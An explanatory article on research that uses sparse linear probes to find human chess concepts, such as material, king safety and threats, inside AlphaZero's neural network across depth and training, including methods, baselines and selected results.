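# Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network: where they are encoded and when they emerge in training

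## What is AlphaZero, and what was its network trained to do?

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The AI laboratory DeepMind presented it in December 2017. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself, without human games or the expert advice written into earlier chess programs of comparable strength. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that after about four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

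Human players explain games like these using concepts such as material and king safety. People developed these concepts over centuries, and nobody put them into AlphaZero, yet many of them can be read off the numbers inside its neural network. Most of the evidence comes from *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, in which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested the network for many human concepts, at every depth and at many points in its training.

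Researchers had already found human concepts in other neural networks. Image classifiers contain units that respond to recognisable things in a picture, and some language models reproduce the parse trees of sentences. But McGrath and colleagues point out that all those networks had learned from data that people made, and that the classifiers had learned to sort pictures into categories that people chose. A human concept in such a network may simply have come from the data. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that even AlphaZero's ancestor AlphaGo first learned Go from databases of games, and that only AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, relied on self-play. AlphaZero learned without human games, so if its network contains a concept like king safety, the concept most likely comes from the game itself. One might then expect to find understandable concepts in other self-taught systems. If the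 network contained no such concepts, people would have little hope of following a faithful explanation of the program's decisions.

Chess history happened only once, so nobody can tell whether players would discover the same principles in the same order if it happened again. Nenad Tomašev, who co-wrote the study, told Doggers in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that AlphaZero can serve as a "Petri dish" for that question because researchers can train it from scratch as often as they like.

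The preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, went online on 17 November 2021 and was revised ten days later and again on 18 August 2022. *PNAS* published the journal version on 14 November 2022. Most of the nine authors worked at DeepMind or elsewhere in Google; one of the others is Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. The authors released some of their data but neither the code nor the trained network, which they called technically infeasible to share, so outsiders cannot simply rerun the tests. Several of them later searched the network for chess ideas unknown to people, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

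### A network and a search

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a Monte Carlo tree search. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a position and outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search explores continuations before the program chooses a move.

The search runs repeated simulations, each following one line of moves from the current position. At each step, it favours moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good positions. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for each move that led there. In competitive games, the program then plays the move it visited most often. The network's guidance makes the search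 very selective. In its match with Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million.

McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone. The probabilities it assigns to moves before any search are called its prior because the search then revises them. AlphaZero therefore does not always play the move with the highest prior. The network can also play by itself, and *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes two simple ways to do this. One uses only the move probabilities, by limiting the search to a single position. The other uses only the value estimate, by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best. In the same experiments, the complete program ran 400 simulations per move.

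This restriction means that the study covers what AlphaZero works out by trying moves in the search only if the network has learned it through training. The network does learn some of the search's results this way.

### From the board to a prediction

The network receives a position as a stack of 119 grids, each with 8 × 8 numbers, one per square. Twelve grids show where the pieces stand, one for each of the six types of piece on each side. Each has a 1 on the squares occupied by that side's pieces of that type and a 0 elsewhere. Two more grids record whether the position has occurred before, since a third occurrence makes a draw. The stack includes these fourteen grids for the current position and each of the previous seven, for a total of 112. The last seven grids each repeat a single value on every square. They give the colour of the side to move, the move count, each player's two castling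 rights (castling is a joint move of king and rook) and the number of moves without progress, because fifty of those also make a draw. The encoding orients the board from the perspective of the side to move, so the network's input describes pieces mainly as "own" and "opposing" rather than White and Black.

The input grids don't include material counts, attacked squares or checks. Older chess networks were given features of this kind. Silver and colleagues mention NeuroChess, which used 175 handcrafted features, and Giraffe, whose input included maps of mobility and of the attackers and defenders of each square. Finding a concept of mobility inside Giraffe would therefore be unsurprising, whereas AlphaZero's network would have to compute it from the placement of the pieces.

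The computation runs through 20 stages, the residual blocks. Each outputs a new stack of 8 × 8 grids, now 256 deep, which comes to 16,384 numbers. These are the block's activations, and they follow a simple rule:

z(d+1) = z(d) + f(z(d))

Here z(d) stands for the activations at depth d, and f for the calculation that the next block performs. A block, in other words, adds a correction to what it received and hands on the sum. Information from an early block can travel to the end of the network this way, although a later block may also cancel it. Each block has its own parameters, so the fifth may do quite different work from the fifteenth, and it makes sense to ask at what depth a concept appears. (The Chessprogramming wiki describes the same structure as one plain convolutional layer followed by 19 residual blocks. That also gives 20 stages, and it accounts for the start, where 119 grids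 must become 256 before there is anything of the right size to add to.)

Each block contains two 3 × 3 convolutions in sequence. A 3 × 3 convolution calculates the new numbers for a square from the old numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Information can therefore move one square per convolution and two squares per block. But a rook in one corner can check a king at the far end of the same edge, seven squares away. If the first stage is a single convolution and each later stage is a pair, the reach after successive stages is one square, then three, five and seven, so the numbers on the king's square cannot reflect that rook before the fourth stage. The check also requires the squares between them to be empty. The design therefore causes some delay, over successive stages, before long-range concepts become readable, whatever the network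 learns. Silver and colleagues conceded that chess is arguably "less innately suited" to this design than Go, whose rules depend on adjacent points.

After the last block, the network divides into two short branches, or heads. The policy head produces the prior. It identifies a move by the square where the piece starts and by one of 73 ways of leaving it: 56 for straight and diagonal moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight for knight moves and nine for promoting a pawn to a piece other than a queen. With 64 starting squares, this gives 4,672 moves, nearly all of them illegal in any given position. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

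The value head outputs a number between −1 and 1, the expected result for the side to move, where −1 is a certain loss and 1 is a certain win. Neither head can do much chess computation, so the blocks are the place to look for concepts. The policy head consists of two 1 × 1 convolutions, which mix the 256 numbers on a square but add nothing from neighbouring squares. Any information from elsewhere on the board that affects a knight move must therefore be encoded at the knight's own square by the end of block 20.

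### The training loop

Training starts from random parameters, so AlphaZero's play is close to random at first. AlphaZero plays games against itself, running 800 simulations for every move. It chooses moves with probability proportional to their visit counts instead of always choosing the most-visited move, and it adds random noise to the prior at the root of each search so that it occasionally tries unpromising moves. Training adjusts the network's parameters to fit the positions from these games, and AlphaZero uses the updated network to play more games.

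In the runs that McGrath and colleagues examined, a buffer held the most recent million positions, and the training process took at most 30 from any one game. Each training step drew a batch of 4,096 positions and made one small adjustment to the network. Every 1,000 steps, the newest network took over generating games. Between these updates, the network made about four million draws from the buffer, learning from games played by a slightly older version of itself. The runs lasted a million steps, a length McGrath and colleagues call arbitrary. DeepMind's original chess run stopped at 700,000 steps, after nine hours and 44 million games.

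The learning rate controls how large each adjustment to the network's weights is. Silver and colleagues report that in the original run it started at 0.2 and fell three times, each time to a tenth of its previous value. If a learning curve bends at one of these drops, the reason may have little to do with chess.

What the adjustments aim at fits on one line. The network's parameters change so as to reduce this quantity, the loss:

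loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game (1, 0 or −1), not the activations it stood for in the earlier formula, and v is the value head's prediction of that result. The first term grows with the prediction's error. The second term is smallest when the prior p matches π, the search's distribution of visits over the moves. The third term penalizes large parameters θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

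The value head therefore learns to predict the result of a fast game, with deliberately added noise, between two copies of the current program. This is close to the position's objective merit, but not identical to it. The policy head learns to produce immediately the answer that the search needed 800 simulations to find. The review *Chess AI* describes this as training the policy to "look ahead". A better policy improves the search, which in turn gives the policy a better training target, so the program improves as the cycle repeats.

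The loss does not reward humanlike play or activations that match human concepts. But AlphaZero did not start entirely from nothing. Silver and colleagues report that it was given the rules, which the search uses to generate positions and recognise the end of a game, and that its inputs and outputs were structured to match the board. The designers also used the typical number of legal moves to scale the noise, and they counted overlong games as draws. The input also sorts the pieces into six types, but nothing AlphaZero was given ranks those types by value.

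### What chess players call things

By contrast, programmers designed the evaluation in Stockfish 8, the version in DeepMind's matches, by hand. They wrote separate functions to score particular aspects of a position, gave each a weight, and added up the weighted scores. These functions encoded concepts that any club player uses.

Material is the pieces each side has left. The classical values, which Doggers lists, are nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or a knight and one for a pawn. An attack on the king is called check, and if the king cannot escape, it is checkmate and the game is over, so the king has no point value. Mobility is how freely the pieces can move. A bishop shut in behind its own pawns still counts as three points of material but has almost no mobility. King safety depends on how exposed the king is, for instance whether pawns shelter it and how many enemy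 pieces attack the squares around it.

A threat is an attack that will win something unless the opponent responds, such as a pawn attacking a rook. A piece is pinned when moving it off a line would expose a more valuable piece behind it to attack. If the piece behind is the king, the move is illegal. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own file (column) or the files next to it. Passed pawns are dangerous because a pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes another piece, nearly always a queen.

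Players letter the files (columns) a to h and number the ranks (rows) 1 to 8 from White's side. The notation "1. e4" means that White's first move puts a pawn on the square e4. Capital letters stand for the other pieces: K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, and N for knight, because K is already used for the king. A numbered move includes a turn by each side, while a ply is one side's turn. The Ruy Lopez opening, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, is therefore five plies long. Dots mark a Black move written on its own, as in the common reply 3... a6.

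## How do researchers look for a human chess concept inside the network?

Researchers need an explicit definition of a concept before they can search for it in the network, even though a player can recognise an unsafe king without being able to define one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* defines a concept as a function, written in advance by a person, that turns a position into a number. McGrath and colleagues computed that number for many thousands of positions and ran the same positions through the network. They then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict the number from the 16,384 activations of a single block. If the probe also predicts well on new positions, the concept is decodable from that block.

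### Turning chess ideas into numbers

The bishop pair is about as simple as a concept gets. Each side starts with one bishop on the light squares and one on the dark, and a bishop never changes colour. Players like to keep both, because together they can reach the whole board. As a function:

c(z⁰) = 1 if the side to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

Here z⁰ is the network's input, which describes the position. Other concepts take whole-number values, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or continuous values, such as a chess engine's overall score.

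Researchers who study other kinds of network often have to define a concept by collecting examples of it. Chess programmers had already done much of the work of defining chess concepts, and most of the complicated functions in the study come from Stockfish 8. Its mobility score depends on the number of squares the pieces attack. Its king safety score combines the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king, the strength of the king's shelter and the number of pawns nearby, with a penalty if the king stands on a side of the board without pawns. "King safety" in the results means this score, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that another engine would have given different values and that no individual grandmaster's judgement is equivalent to Stockfish's.

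Stockfish 8 supplies 93 concepts, all derived from thirteen basic scores. Nine of the scores (knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space) come in three forms, one for the player to move, one for the opponent, and one for the difference between them. The other four (material, imbalance, pawns and the total) exist only as a difference. Each form has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a "phased" value, which is a weighted sum of the other two that depends on how far the game has progressed. For example, if a position were exactly halfway between middlegame and endgame, a middlegame value of 40 and an endgame value of 20 would give a phased value of 30. This makes 9 × 3 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 93 concepts. McGrath and colleagues concentrate on the phased differences because Stockfish itself uses these to evaluate a position.

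In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the same Stockfish scores to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's training method. They explain how to convert the scores from White's point of view to that of the player to move. When it is Black's turn, Black's scores become "mine", White's become "opponent", and all the signs flip. They also report that the endgame versions of the queen and space scores are zero in every position, so for six of the 93 concepts there is nothing to predict.

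McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 functions for narrower features, many of which return yes or no. The fork functions, for instance, return "yes" if a pawn, knight, bishop or rook attacks two pieces of higher value and is not pinned. A mate threat means that the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the player to move passed. Several functions describe the pawn structure, such as the number of isolated pawns, which have no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files. A second, simpler material function adds up the classical point values, whereas Stockfish's material score changes with the phase of the game.

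Eight of these functions don't really fit the definition of a concept. They record whether the next move in the actual game was a capture on a particular square, such as e3. Two games can reach the same position and continue differently, so the position alone doesn't always determine the answer.

Stockfish 8 was already old when the study appeared, but Sandmann and colleagues explain why newer versions were unsuitable. Version 12, released in 2020, made a small neural network the main evaluation, and the developers removed the handwritten one entirely in 2023. Looking for one neural network's output inside another would not have shown whether either contained human ideas. According to *Chess AI*, the developers had trained Stockfish's network to predict what the handwritten evaluation would give after a moderately deep search.

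McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8 to allow comparison with earlier observations, although versions 9 to 11 still had handwritten evaluations too. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had analysed AlphaZero's games against Stockfish 8 in their book *Game Changer* (2019). Later versions play better, but this doesn't matter because the study uses the scores to define concepts, not as the truth about a position.

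### The positions

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 human games at random from the archive of ChessBase, a chess database company, and computed the concept values and AlphaZero's activations for every position. They then removed duplicate positions by comparing their FEN strings, a standard way of writing a position as one line of text. Otherwise, popular opening positions would have appeared in both the data for fitting the probes and the data for testing them.

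From what remained, they sampled 100,000 positions for fitting each continuous concept, 30,000 for validation (choosing a setting of the probe) and 30,000 for the final test. For yes/no concepts, they sampled equal numbers of positions with each answer. If only one position in a hundred contained a pinned queen, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 99% of the time on an ordinary sample, but only 50% on a balanced one. Balancing limited the training sets because examples of the rarer answer ran out, and the smallest set had 50,363 positions.

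The researchers sampled individual positions rather than whole games, so a training position and a test position can come from the same game, one move apart. This probably matters little for continuous concepts. If a game lasts about 80 plies, 100,000 games contain about eight million positions, of which the researchers used only 2%. The scores for rare yes/no concepts are more likely to be affected, because the sample must include a much larger share of the "yes" positions, and a pin can last for several moves. Some of these scores may therefore be slightly too high.

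McGrath and colleagues preferred human games to AlphaZero's own because self-play changes as the program improves. An early checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through training) reaches very different positions than a strong one does. If every checkpoint is tested on the same human positions, a change in a probe's score between checkpoints must come from the network.

### The probe

For a continuous concept, the probe is a weighted sum of all the activations that a block outputs:

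g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The z's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. For a yes/no concept, the probe puts this sum through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88. An output above 0.5 counts as "yes".

Fitting the probe leaves the network unchanged. Only the weights and the constant vary, to make this quantity as small as possible:

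(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|)

The first part is the squared difference between the prediction and the concept's true value, averaged over the N training positions. The second part, an L1 penalty, grows with the absolute size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. McGrath and colleagues tried λ values of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for continuous concepts, and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes/no concepts. They used the validation positions to choose one value for each probe.

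The probe has 16,384 weights but only 100,000 training positions, or about six positions per weight, and only about three for the rarest concept. Without a penalty, it could fit coincidences in the training positions and then fail on new ones. Under the L1 penalty, a weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. When λ is 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.5 must reduce the average squared error by at least 0.005. Most weights don't reduce the error enough, so the fitting sets them to exactly zero. A penalty on the squares of the weights could leave thousands of small weights nonzero, because the square of a small weight is tiny.

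The result is a sparse probe, which uses only a small part of the block's output. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) uses the same penalty on a different chess network to find the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes a concept. However, a sparse probe can miss a concept that the network spreads over many activations.

A more flexible probe, such as a second neural network, would often predict better, but it might learn to calculate mobility from the placement of the pieces. Its success would then show little about AlphaZero. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe's results depend on what the probe itself can learn as well as on the representations it is given. McGrath and colleagues kept the probe simple so that AlphaZero's network would have to do any complicated calculation.

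The researchers fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, depth and checkpoint. With 209 concepts and 21 depths (the raw input and 20 blocks), that comes to 4,389 probes per checkpoint. They also repeated this on a second training run with a different seed, in case the first was unusual.

### Scoring a probe

For continuous concepts, the score is r-squared, calculated on the test positions:

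r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose a concept has the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 in four positions, and a probe predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5. The errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the squared errors add up to 2. The mean value is 3, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. R-squared is therefore 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that always predicted 3 would have an r-squared of 0, and a probe can have a negative r-squared if it does worse than that on new positions.

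R-squared measures errors relative to how much the concept varies. If the true values had been 2, 3, 3 and 4, the squared distances from the mean would have added up to only 2, and errors of the same size would have given a score of 0. A low score can therefore mean that the concept varies little across positions.

For yes/no concepts, the score is

s = 2 × (fraction correct) − 1

A probe that answers correctly for eight positions out of ten scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Guessing at random on a balanced set gives about 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. (The formula printed in the preprint adds up the correct answers without dividing by the number of positions, which would give this probe a score of 15. The journal version describes the score correctly, as accuracy rescaled so that 50% becomes zero.)

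McGrath and colleagues write that this rescaling allows direct comparison with the continuous concepts, but the two scores are comparable only at 0 and 1. The probe with eight correct answers out of ten has an s of 0.6. If its answers are treated as predictions of 0 or 1, the two mistakes give a sum of squared errors of 2. The squared distances from the mean of 0.5 add up to 2.5, so r-squared is only 0.2. A yes/no concept that scores 0.6 is therefore not necessarily easier to decode than a continuous one that scores 0.5. Comparing the same concept at different depths or checkpoints avoids this problem.

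### What the scores need to beat

McGrath and colleagues compare the probe's scores with three baselines, because a high score alone doesn't show that AlphaZero learned anything. The probe might have predicted the concept just as well without the network.

One baseline is a probe fitted to the raw input, the 119 grids that describe the position. If this probe predicts the concept as well as one fitted to block 10, the first ten blocks have not made it any easier to predict.

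Even a simple concept can score low on the raw input. To detect the bishop pair, for example, a probe could add up the 64 numbers in the grid for the player's own bishops, since two bishops almost always means one of each colour. But this sum needs 64 weights. Even with λ at 0.01, the lowest value tried for yes/no concepts, setting every weight to 1 would add 0.64 to the quantity that the fitting minimises, while answering 0.5 for every position would add only 0.25. The penalty therefore rules out this simple count unless a later block has gathered the information into fewer numbers.

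Another baseline is the untrained network, whose parameters are still random. It already turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, each a different mixture of the inputs, and some of these may happen to help a probe predict the concept. Comparing the trained network with the untrained one separates this effect from what the network learned.

For the last baseline, the researchers replaced the concept with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The probes scored zero everywhere, which shows that they were not succeeding by memorising positions. This is a weaker check than the random tasks Hewitt and Liang designed for language models. In those tasks, a given word has the same random label in the training and test data, so a probe can learn the labels on its own. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the resulting measure, selectivity, which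 is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. In the chess study, every position has its own random number and no position occurs twice, so even a very powerful probe would score about zero on the test positions. The baseline therefore can't show how much of a probe's score on a real concept comes from the probe's own learning. Using a simple probe is a better way to limit that learning.

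### How can a later block contain more than the input?

There is something odd about a score that rises from one block to the next. The input describes the whole position, and the position settles whether there is a fork or a bishop pair. The input must therefore contain all the information about these concepts before the network has done anything. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, makes this precise. If Z₁ is calculated from X, and Z₂ from Z₁ alone, then

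I(X; Z₁) ≥ I(X; Z₂)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A block can lose information about the position, but it can't create any.

The answer is that the network makes the information easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In the standard theory, the coded messages contain the enemy's plans in full, since someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. For anyone else they are useless until someone deciphers them. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer who can use only a certain set of prediction rules, which they call V:

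I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Let V be the set of rules an observer can use to predict Y. H_V(Y) is the observer's average surprise at the value of Y when using the best rule in V without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise when using the best rule after seeing X. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), is called predictive V-information and measures how much X helps this observer predict Y. If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is more limited, performing a calculation on X can increase the V-information.

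Suppose that each side has one bishop left, and a linear probe has to predict whether the bishops stand on squares of opposite colours. Let a be 1 if the player's bishop is on a light square and 0 if it is on a dark one, and let b be the same for the opponent's bishop. The answer is "yes" when a and b differ. Although a and b determine the answer, no weighted sum of them does better than predicting 0.5 every time if all four combinations are equally common, so r-squared is 0. Now suppose that a block computes a − b and b − a and replaces negative results with zero, as AlphaZero's blocks can. The results, max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), add up to 1 when the colours differ and 0 when they match, so a linear probe that uses them has an r-squared of 1.

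Xu and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to linear rules, predictive V-information equals r-squared times the variance of the concept. In the earlier example with the values 0, 2, 4 and 6, the variance is 20/4 = 5. If the best linear probe scored 0.9, the V-information would be 4.5. The variance depends only on the test positions, so it is the same for every block and checkpoint. When the best linear r-squared rises, the information available to a linear observer therefore rises in proportion. The sparse probes only approximate this, because the penalty can keep them from reaching the best linear fit. The theorem also doesn't cover the score for yes/no concepts.

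*Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general, which create no new information but can make existing information more usable. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations can contain a lot of information about something in a highly nonlinear form that is of little use to a limited observer.

### Reading a what-when-where plot

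For each concept, McGrath and colleagues arranged the scores in a grid, with network depth on one axis and training steps on the other. They call this a what-when-where plot, which shows *what* the concept is, *when* in training it becomes decodable, and *where* in the network. The table below is a small version with invented scores.

| Depth | Step 0 | 16k steps | 64k steps | 1,000k steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
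| Raw input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Block 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Block 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Block 20 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The grid includes two of the baselines. The top row is the raw input, which training doesn't affect, so its scores are all the same. The first column is the untrained network. Its scores are barely higher than the input's, so passing the position through blocks with random weights does little to make this concept decodable.

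Each row shows when in training the concept becomes decodable at that depth. At block 10, the score hardly changes in the first 16,000 steps, and most of the increase comes between 16,000 and 64,000. Each column shows where in the network the concept becomes decodable at that point in training. At 64,000 steps, the score rises from block to block until block 10 and then stays level. At a million steps, most of the rise occurs by block 5.

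Real plots can be read in the same way. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes the plot for the bishop pair, where the scores are highest very late in training and in the middle to late blocks. The plot shows when a sparse probe can predict the bishop pair from a few activations. The network may have started using both bishops long before then, which could explain why such a simple concept scores highest so late.

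If the scores are high everywhere, including the top row, the concept was easy to predict from the input and the plot reveals little about the network. If they are low everywhere, the network may not compute the concept at all, or it may encode it in a way that a sparse linear probe can't detect. When a score falls with depth, as in the last column of the table (from 0.78 at block 10 to 0.45 at block 20), the later blocks may have discarded the information after using it, or they may have kept it in a nonlinear form.

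## Which concepts can be read from the network, and at what depth?

In the trained network, probes for most concepts score low on the raw input, improve quickly over the early blocks, and stay level from about block 10 onwards. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network has finished computing these concepts by about its halfway point. The later blocks must do something else, such as choosing the move or computing features that the study did not probe for. The second training run produced much the same plots.

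The probes reached their scores using only a small fraction of each block's activations. The L1 penalty forces any probe to use few activations, so the finding is that the probes were accurate despite this limit. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network's channels (the 256 grids that make up a block's output) specialise, and that their specialities partly overlap with human concepts.

Not every concept follows the common profile:

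| Concept | Probe score by depth in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Rises; r-squared above 0.75 after ten blocks |
| Check; capture of a queen | Rises over the early blocks |
| Mate threat | Rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish's threats score | Rises, peaks early, then drops |
| Stockfish's imbalance score | Peaks early, then drops |
| Stockfish's middlegame material score | Peaks early, then drops |
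| Classical material, one side | High everywhere, even on the raw input |
| Classical material, difference | Rises with depth |
| Own pawns on the colour of one's bishop | Low everywhere |

### The total score

The probe for Stockfish's total score reaches an r-squared above 0.75 after ten blocks, in the checkpoint at 64,000 steps and in later ones, although one might expect this score to be among the hardest concepts to decode because it combines all of Stockfish's other scores. An r-squared above 0.75 means that the squared errors total less than a quarter of the squared distances from the mean, so the probe's typical error is less than half the typical distance. If the scores typically lay two pawns from the mean, for instance, the probe would typically be off by less than one pawn.

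Even the decodable concepts fall far short of an r-squared of 1, which leaves much of what the network does unexplained, as one commenter pointed out in an online discussion of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. For the total score, however, 1 was never a realistic target. That score is one engine's evaluation, and there was no reason to expect AlphaZero, which beat that engine, to match it exactly.

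Stockfish's total score is also easier for a linear probe to predict than it sounds, because of how Stockfish calculates it. A University of Vermont page reproduces part of Stockfish's code for evaluating the middlegame. The code adds up terms for the values of the pieces, the squares they stand on, pawns, mobility, threats, space and other features. Nearly every term is one side's score minus the other's. If linear probes could predict every term, adding up their weights would give a linear probe for the total.

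A probe could predict the total score well and still miss most of the variation in the space term. R-squared for the total depends mostly on the terms that vary most, and material is surely one of them, since a missing queen changes the total far more than an isolated pawn does.

### Checks, captures and threats

The scores for check, for capturing a queen and for Stockfish's threats all rise gradually over the early blocks. This is largely because the network is convolutional, so information needs several blocks to cross the board. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe on the earliest blocks can predict the capture of a queen only when the capturing piece is near it. Each further block adds captures from farther away, which raises the score. They saw the same gradual rise in a broad range of concepts related to threats.

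They also observed the spread more directly using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations by adding together a small set of recurring patterns. Some of these patterns mark where pieces can move diagonally. In the first layer, the diagonal patterns cover only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board.

It takes three 3 × 3 convolutions in a row to reach three squares, so the first layer may include both the opening convolution and a complete block. If so, a check from seven squares away could become readable in the third layer, one layer earlier than if the first layer were a single convolution.

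Even when the network has finished such a calculation, a sparse probe may be unable to use all of it. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active on the queen's square whenever the queen can be captured, and zero everywhere else. To use this channel fully, a probe would need a weight for every square. Because each weight adds to the penalty, the probe might keep only the weights for squares where players capture queens most often. It would then miss captures on other squares, even though the channel marks them.

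It is not quite clear whose queen is in danger in the published plot. The caption describes the player to move capturing the opponent's queen. But in the text the function is called "can_capture_queen_opponent", and by the naming rules in the paper's list of concepts, that ending means the opponent does the capturing.

The scores are relatively low for Stockfish's threats function, which covers several situations, such as undefended pieces, pawns that can safely advance to attack a bigger piece, and rooks that attack through another piece. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may value some of these threats differently from Stockfish, or that it may spread the information over so many activations that the penalty keeps the probe from using it. They think the spreading at least partly explains the low scores, because probes predict specific threats, such as mate threats and queen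 captures, with high accuracy.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because high accuracy on specific threats suggests that the network computes threats, but not that it values them as Stockfish does. The specific threats are also yes/no concepts, while Stockfish's threats score is continuous, and the accuracy formulas for the two kinds of concept are comparable only at 0 and 1.

The score for mate threat keeps rising through the network, while the scores for most other concepts level off. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers process threats further. Recognising a mate threat means finding a move with which the opponent would give check, then establishing that the king would have no safe square and that no piece could capture the attacker or block the check. All these conditions depend on where pieces can move, which the network works out over several blocks.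 Any calculation that uses this information has to come later, which may be why mate threat takes longer.

### The puzzle of the material difference

McGrath and colleagues also tested the simple material count, which adds up the classical point values, for the player to move, the opponent and the difference between them. Probes easily predict either side's count at every depth, including the raw input, and at every point in training, as expected given that the input grids show all the pieces. But they can predict the difference only after training, and their score increases with depth.

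This is odd, because subtracting one count from the other should not make the task any harder for a linear probe. Suppose that one probe predicts the player's material m and another predicts the opponent's material o:

m = w·z + b

o = u·z + d

Here w and u are the two lists of weights, z is the list of activations (or input numbers), and b and d are constants. Subtracting gives

m − o = (w − u)·z + (b − d)

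Subtracting one linear probe from another gives another weighted sum plus a constant, so a single linear probe can predict the difference between the counts exactly wherever linear probes can predict both counts exactly. This is true of the raw input, where each count is a sum over the pieces in the grids. A low score for the difference there must come from the penalty on the weights, because the information is present and linear.

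A rough calculation shows how this could happen. To count one side's material from the input, a probe needs a weight of 9 on each of the 64 squares in the queen grid, 5 on each square in the rook grid, 3 on each square in the bishop and knight grids, and 1 on each of the 48 squares where a pawn can stand. These weights add up to 1,328. With λ at 0.003, the lowest value McGrath and colleagues tried, the penalty is about 4.

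Each side's material varies a great deal, from 39 points at the start of a game to a handful in the endgame. If the variance is 100, a penalty of 4 is a small price for removing nearly all of the error. The difference requires weights for both sides' pieces, so the penalty doubles to about 8. But the two sides have nearly equal material in most positions. If the variance of the difference is only 4, always predicting the mean costs about half as much as counting exactly. (The variances are invented, and the calculation assumes that the probes predict the raw point values.)

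A probe can also estimate one side's material from simple cues. Material falls as the game goes on, so a single weight on the input's move counter gives a rough estimate. No cue this simple shows which side is ahead.

McGrath and colleagues likewise conclude that the penalty limits the probe to a small part of the input, and that the later layers encode the material difference compactly. For example, because activations are never negative, a block might encode the difference in two of them, one for a lead and one for a deficit. A probe would then need only the weights 1 and −1, with a penalty of 0.006.

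The plot reveals that AlphaZero's network collects information about material from all over the board in a few places, which is useful for predicting who will win. A linear probe could in principle have found the same information in the input. The rising scores of other concepts may partly reflect this kind of collection too. Larger activations could also raise the scores, because a probe needs only half the weight for an activation that is twice as large.

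### Concepts that fade

Probes for three of Stockfish's scores (threats, imbalance and material in the middlegame) do best in an early layer of the well-trained network and much worse in later ones. The imbalance score compares the numbers of each type of piece on the two sides, for instance by rewarding a pair of bishops against a bishop and a knight.

The two versions of the study label these plots differently. The preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* labels one plot as material score and the next as imbalance, and notes that imbalance becomes less predictable from later layers after 100,000 training steps. In the journal version, both plots are labelled "material score", and the same note accompanies the second. The second label is almost certainly a mistake, because the authors refer to the same figure when they write that imbalance can be predicted from early layers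 but not from the last block.

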